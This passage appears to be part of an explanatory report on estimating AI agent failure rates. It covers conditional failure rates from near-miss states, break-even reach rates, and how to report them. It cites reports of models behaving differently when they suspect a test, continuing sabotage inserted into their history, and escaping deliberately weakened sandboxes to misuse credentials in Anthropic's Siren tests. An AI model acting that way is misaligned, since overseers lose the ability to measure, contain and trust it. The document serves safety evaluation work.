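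A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and neither shows that it acted differently as a result. Anthropic has looked for such an effect in its automated audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

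The direction matters because a constructed state gives an upper limit only if the agent is at least as likely to fail there as in real use. Suppose the company's new agent deletes the data in 60% of forks when it takes the situation as real, but in only 20% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of forks, the measured rate is

0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 0.22

If the agent never suspects a test in real use, the correct figure is 60%. The testers can't fix the estimate by keeping only the forks in which the agent didn't mention a test. About 40 of 1,000 forks would remain, and these could be unusual in other ways. For example, the agent may have acted before reasoning much.

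Wrongly suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model more dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues built copies of UK AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 had reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real people. In the copies, it often reasoned the same way and gave invalid reasons for its conclusion. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend treating harmful behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in one.

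Making a test environment more realistic does not always prevent models from recognizing it as a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes software built to make tests look more like real use. On ordinary tasks, models classified the resulting transcripts almost as they did transcripts from real deployments. They could still tell the difference in scenarios designed to give the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, often because the situation was unusually sensitive and had high stakes. The researchers think this awareness may be partly unavoidable. They found no clear sabotage, and every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm, but this is less reassuring because the models could recognize the scenarios.

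The company has the same difficulty. Its testers can copy the real system's file names, error messages and delays, but a test about production passwords has to include one.

### Starting after misbehavior has begun

Some testers go further and write the misbehavior into the agent's history. UK AISI did this in its sabotage test, in which Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time. Developers often use the term "prefill" for text that testers insert as a model's own output. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to prefills.

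It is risky to use the 7% as the last factor in a product whose first factor is the chance that the model starts sabotage by itself, because the two may share a hidden cause. An unusual instruction or a misunderstanding of its task, for example, may lead a model both to start sabotage and to continue it. A model that has only inherited a record of sabotage may lack that cause, so the 7% could be far too low for a model that began on its own. It could also be too high if models tend to continue whatever they appear to have been doing.

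The answer may also depend on whether a model can tell that it didn't write the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that language models recognize and react to their own output after the further training that turns them into assistants. In one experiment, the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to finish the answer, look for signs such as an abrupt change of style, and judge whether the beginning was its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test of eight models, which had to judge after a conversation whether all their earlier turns were really their own. If a model recognizes that it didn't write the inserted misbehavior, runs restarted from that point measure how it responds to finding misbehavior it didn't commit, which may be quite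 different from how it continues its own.

Testers who have some logged near misses can measure how much an invented history changes the failure rate. For each logged state, they can write a version with the same files and permissions but an invented history, then fork the agent from both. If the company's severe states led to deletion in 60% of forks and the handwritten versions in 40%, the testers would know that their invented histories made this agent look safer than it was. They would still have to guess whether the same correction applied to a situation that no log contains.

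The company could also construct less of the state by hiding a password for a replica database in a file in a copy of an ordinary project and running the task from the beginning, instead of writing a transcript in which the agent has already found the password. Anything the agent then did would follow from its own earlier choices. This takes more runs, since many episodes would end without the agent opening the file. If it opened the file in one episode out of five, 1,000 episodes would produce about 200 near misses.

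## What a conditional rate shows when the reach rate is unknown

The company has measured a 25% failure rate from the state in which its new agent has just created an administrator password, but it doesn't know how often the agent would create one. Without this reach rate, the company knows only that this kind of failure is possible and that its overall rate is somewhere between 0%, if the agent never creates a password, and 25%, if it creates one in every episode. The upper limit holds only if the constructed state is at least as dangerous as the ones the agent would reach.

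### Limits on reach and on other routes

A conditional failure rate can be so low that the reach rate hardly matters. If fewer than 1 in 10,000 forks from a near miss end in deletion, then fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes reach the near miss and end in deletion, however common the near miss is. But by the rule of three, showing that the conditional rate is this low would take about 30,000 forks with no deletions.

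A rough upper limit on the reach rate makes the job easier. Together with upper limits on the conditional failure rate and on failures by other routes, it gives an upper limit on the total:

overall failure rate ≤ (limit on reach × limit on conditional rate) + limit on other routes

Suppose the new agent runs 5,000 closely monitored episodes and never creates a password for itself. At 97.5% confidence, the reach rate is at most 7.4 in 10,000. The upper end of the interval for the conditional rate is 31%. Multiplying these two limits gives an upper limit of about 2.3 in 10,000 on the rate of deletions by this route. The two limits hold together with at least 95% confidence.

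The company still needs an upper bound on the rate of failures in episodes that never enter the near-miss set. Even if it knew for certain that its old agent had a reach rate of 0.2% and a conditional failure rate of 15%, the agent's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 99.83%, because those two numbers don't measure failures in the other 99.8% of episodes.

If none of the 5,000 ordinary episodes ended in a deletion of any kind, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 in 10,000 on the overall deletion rate, without any forks. Splitting the failures by route and adding the limits would give a higher figure, so the forks help only if the company can rule out the other routes without relying on those episodes. For instance, it could remove every existing credential with deletion rights from the systems the agent can reach. The limit of 2.3 in 10,000 would then apply to all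 deletions.

### How rare the state would have to be

Instead of estimating the reach rate, testers can calculate the highest one that would be acceptable. If the company wants fewer than 1 deletion in 10,000 episodes, and 15% of near misses end in deletion, the break-even reach rate is

0.0001 / 0.15 ≈ 0.00067

or about 6.7 in 10,000. This makes no allowance for other routes. If they cause 0.5 deletions in 10,000 episodes, only 0.5 remains for this one, and the break-even rate falls to 3.3 in 10,000. If other routes alone reach the target, no reach rate is low enough.

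A manager may find it easier to judge whether an agent finds stray credentials more than once in 1,500 episodes than to guess its failure rate directly. The company's old agent finds them in 20 of 10,000 episodes, which is three times that break-even rate even if there are no other routes.

This approach also needs fewer episodes. About 4,500 episodes without a near miss would show that the reach rate is below 6.7 in 10,000, while showing directly that the deletion rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 episodes without a deletion. The company should still plan for more than 4,500, because an agent with a reach rate of half that 6.7 in 10,000 limit would have only a 22% chance of completing that many without a near miss.

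### When a lower conditional rate means a safer agent

A company can choose the less safe of two agents if it forks both from near-miss states and picks the one that fails less often.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reach rate | 0.2% | 1% |
| Conditional failure rate | 15% | 5% |
| Deletions through near misses, per 10,000 episodes | 3 | 5 |

Agent B looks three times as safe in forks, but it enters the near-miss set five times as often and deletes more data.

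This could easily happen when a more capable model replaces an older one. Anthropic writes on its engineering blog that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, which often get around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

Ignoring failures that don't pass through a near miss, B is safer only if it reaches near misses less than three times as often as A. Testers therefore need only the ratio of the two reach rates. A detector that finds half of each agent's near misses would still give the correct ratio of five. The ratio would be wrong if the detector missed a larger share of one agent's near misses, perhaps because that agent writes less about what it is doing.

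If the agents have no influence over how often near misses happen, the ratio of their reach rates is one. For example, if users paste production passwords into their requests equally often with both agents, the agent with the lower conditional failure rate will also cause fewer deletions using those passwords.

When agents do influence the reach rate, testers can start the runs earlier. Suppose 4% of the company's projects contain a stray password. Agent A finds it in 5% of episodes on those projects and B in 25%, which produces the reach rates in the table. If the testers start both agents at the beginning of tasks in these projects, A deletes the data in 0.75% of runs and B in 1.25%. The test ranks them correctly because it covers both whether the agent finds the password and what it does with it.

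### Anthropic's weakened sandboxes

Anthropic starts its sandbox tests this early. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. The outside resource may be a credential, a file or a service resembling the internet, and nobody tells the model that it may leave the sandbox. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

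Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of all scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Mythos 5.1 did this in 12.7% of all scenarios, and Mythos 5 in 25.8%. If a model must reach outside before it can misuse anything, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models misused something in roughly 2% to 8% of the scenarios in which they reached outside.

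Anthropic ran a separate test of more than 1,800 scenarios, again with deliberately weakened sandboxes. Faisal reports that Mythos 5.2 used outside material in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1% and Mythos 5 in 39%. These rates are conditional on Anthropic having placed the model in a weakened sandbox with something useful outside, but not on the model having already escaped. They also count any use of outside material. For both reasons, they are not directly comparable with Siren's rates of misaligned use.

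The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to rank them. If each model ran about 1,800 scenarios once, 0.2 percentage points is about four scenarios, well within chance variation. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is much larger. Mythos 5.2 would have to encounter situations like these almost 13 times as often as Mythos 5 to use outside material equally often overall. Such use would stay below 1 in 10,000 episodes only if these situations occurred in fewer than about 32 of 10,000 episodes with Mythos 5.2, and fewer than about 2.6 with Mythos 5.

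A more capable model might reach near-miss states more often by finding weaknesses that others miss. These tests give every model a sandbox with a built-in weakness, so they don't measure how often each model would break out of a sandbox that engineers believed was secure. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

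The rates also depend on how Anthropic wrote the scenarios. When Anthropic removed deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure, the rate at which models reached outside in Siren changed by at most 6 percentage points. When it removed instructions that gave a model wide control of its machine or asked for an exhaustive, recorded search, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points for five of the six models. A company that never gives its agents such instructions should expect different results.

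Readers also can't tell from the model's name which system the rates describe. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. When these block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves a response from the older Opus 4.8 instead, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). A risky episode that begins with Fable could therefore continue with a different model.

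### Conditional rates in a safety argument

Developers often argue that a system is safe because it has several layers of protection. A conditional rate measures how often one layer fails after another has already failed. This is useful because it can be hard to predict how often the outer layer will fail. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, a configuration mistake connected models to the real internet, and nobody could have predicted what the models would do next from a low past rate of such mistakes.

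A fixed set of scenarios also lets developers compare versions and test fixes before release. In Siren, a description of the sandbox with six explicit rules made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. When Anthropic combined this with a tool for reporting weaknesses and a system that checks commands before they run, misaligned use fell to zero for five of the six models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

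Zero cases in 1,700 scenarios puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of misaligned use at about 0.18% for scenarios like these. Even at that limit, misaligned use would stay below 1 in 10,000 episodes if fewer than about 6% of episodes involved similar conditions. That requirement would be fairly easy for many companies to meet, so the conditional rate can support a strong argument without a precise reach rate.

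The main objection is that a conditional rate doesn't measure expected harm, which depends on how often failures happen and how much damage each one does. Suppose agent A's deletions cost an average of $20,000 and agent B's cost $5,000, because B usually deletes small tables that are easy to restore. The expected cost per episode is then $6 for A and $2.50 for B, even though B deletes data more often. Neither the forks nor the overall failure rates would show that A's expected cost is higher.

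A low conditional failure rate could also lead developers to neglect the sandbox. According to 杨, Anthropic warns that Siren's results are not probabilities of harm in real use, and that Siren's fixes don't replace configuring and repairing the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims separately that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated. It lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Sandbox results could support part of such an argument, but the claim about expected harm also needs evidence of how often models meet the tested situations in deployment and what they can damage there.

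### From a rate to a number of failures

An overall failure rate of 3 in 10,000 may sound small, but over a million episodes it means

1,000,000 × 0.0003 = 300

deletions through stray credentials. Other routes would add about 50. With the 200-state design's interval of 2.4 to 3.8 in 10,000, the company should expect between about 240 and 380 deletions through stray credentials, plus some chance variation.

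Even a failure with a probability of one in a million has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million independent episodes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million.

A company should therefore decide how many failures it can accept before setting a target failure rate. If it can accept 10 deletions through stray credentials per million episodes, the target is 1 in 100,000. With a conditional failure rate of 15%, the break-even reach rate is about 6.7 in 100,000, one-thirtieth of the old agent's.

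### What testers should report

Readers can turn a conditional rate into a forecast only if the testers publish the details behind it. The table shows what the company could report for its old agent.

| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The agent deletes production data before the episode ends, even if someone later restores it |
| Near-miss set | A working production credential that nobody gave the agent is in its context |
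| Starting states | All 200 first entries in the agent's own log, each successfully rebuilt |
| Forks | Five per state, each run to the end of the episode; intracluster correlation 0.18 |
| Agent and environment | Model version, scaffold, instructions, permissions and safeguards; a replica replaces the production system |
| Conditional failure rate | 15% (12% to 18%) |
| Reach rate | 0.2% of episodes (0.17% to 0.23%), assuming the detector missed none |
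| Failures by other routes | 5 in 100,000 episodes |
| Overall failure rate | 3.5 in 10,000 episodes (2.8 to 4.4) |
| Expected volume | 1 million episodes, with about 350 deletions |

Testers who choose only some of the states should also report each state's probability of being chosen and how many states they could not rebuild. If they construct a state, they should explain why they think it is at least as dangerous as the ones the agent will reach, or say that they don't know. If the reach rate is unknown, they can report the break-even reach rate for a stated target instead of the overall failure rate.
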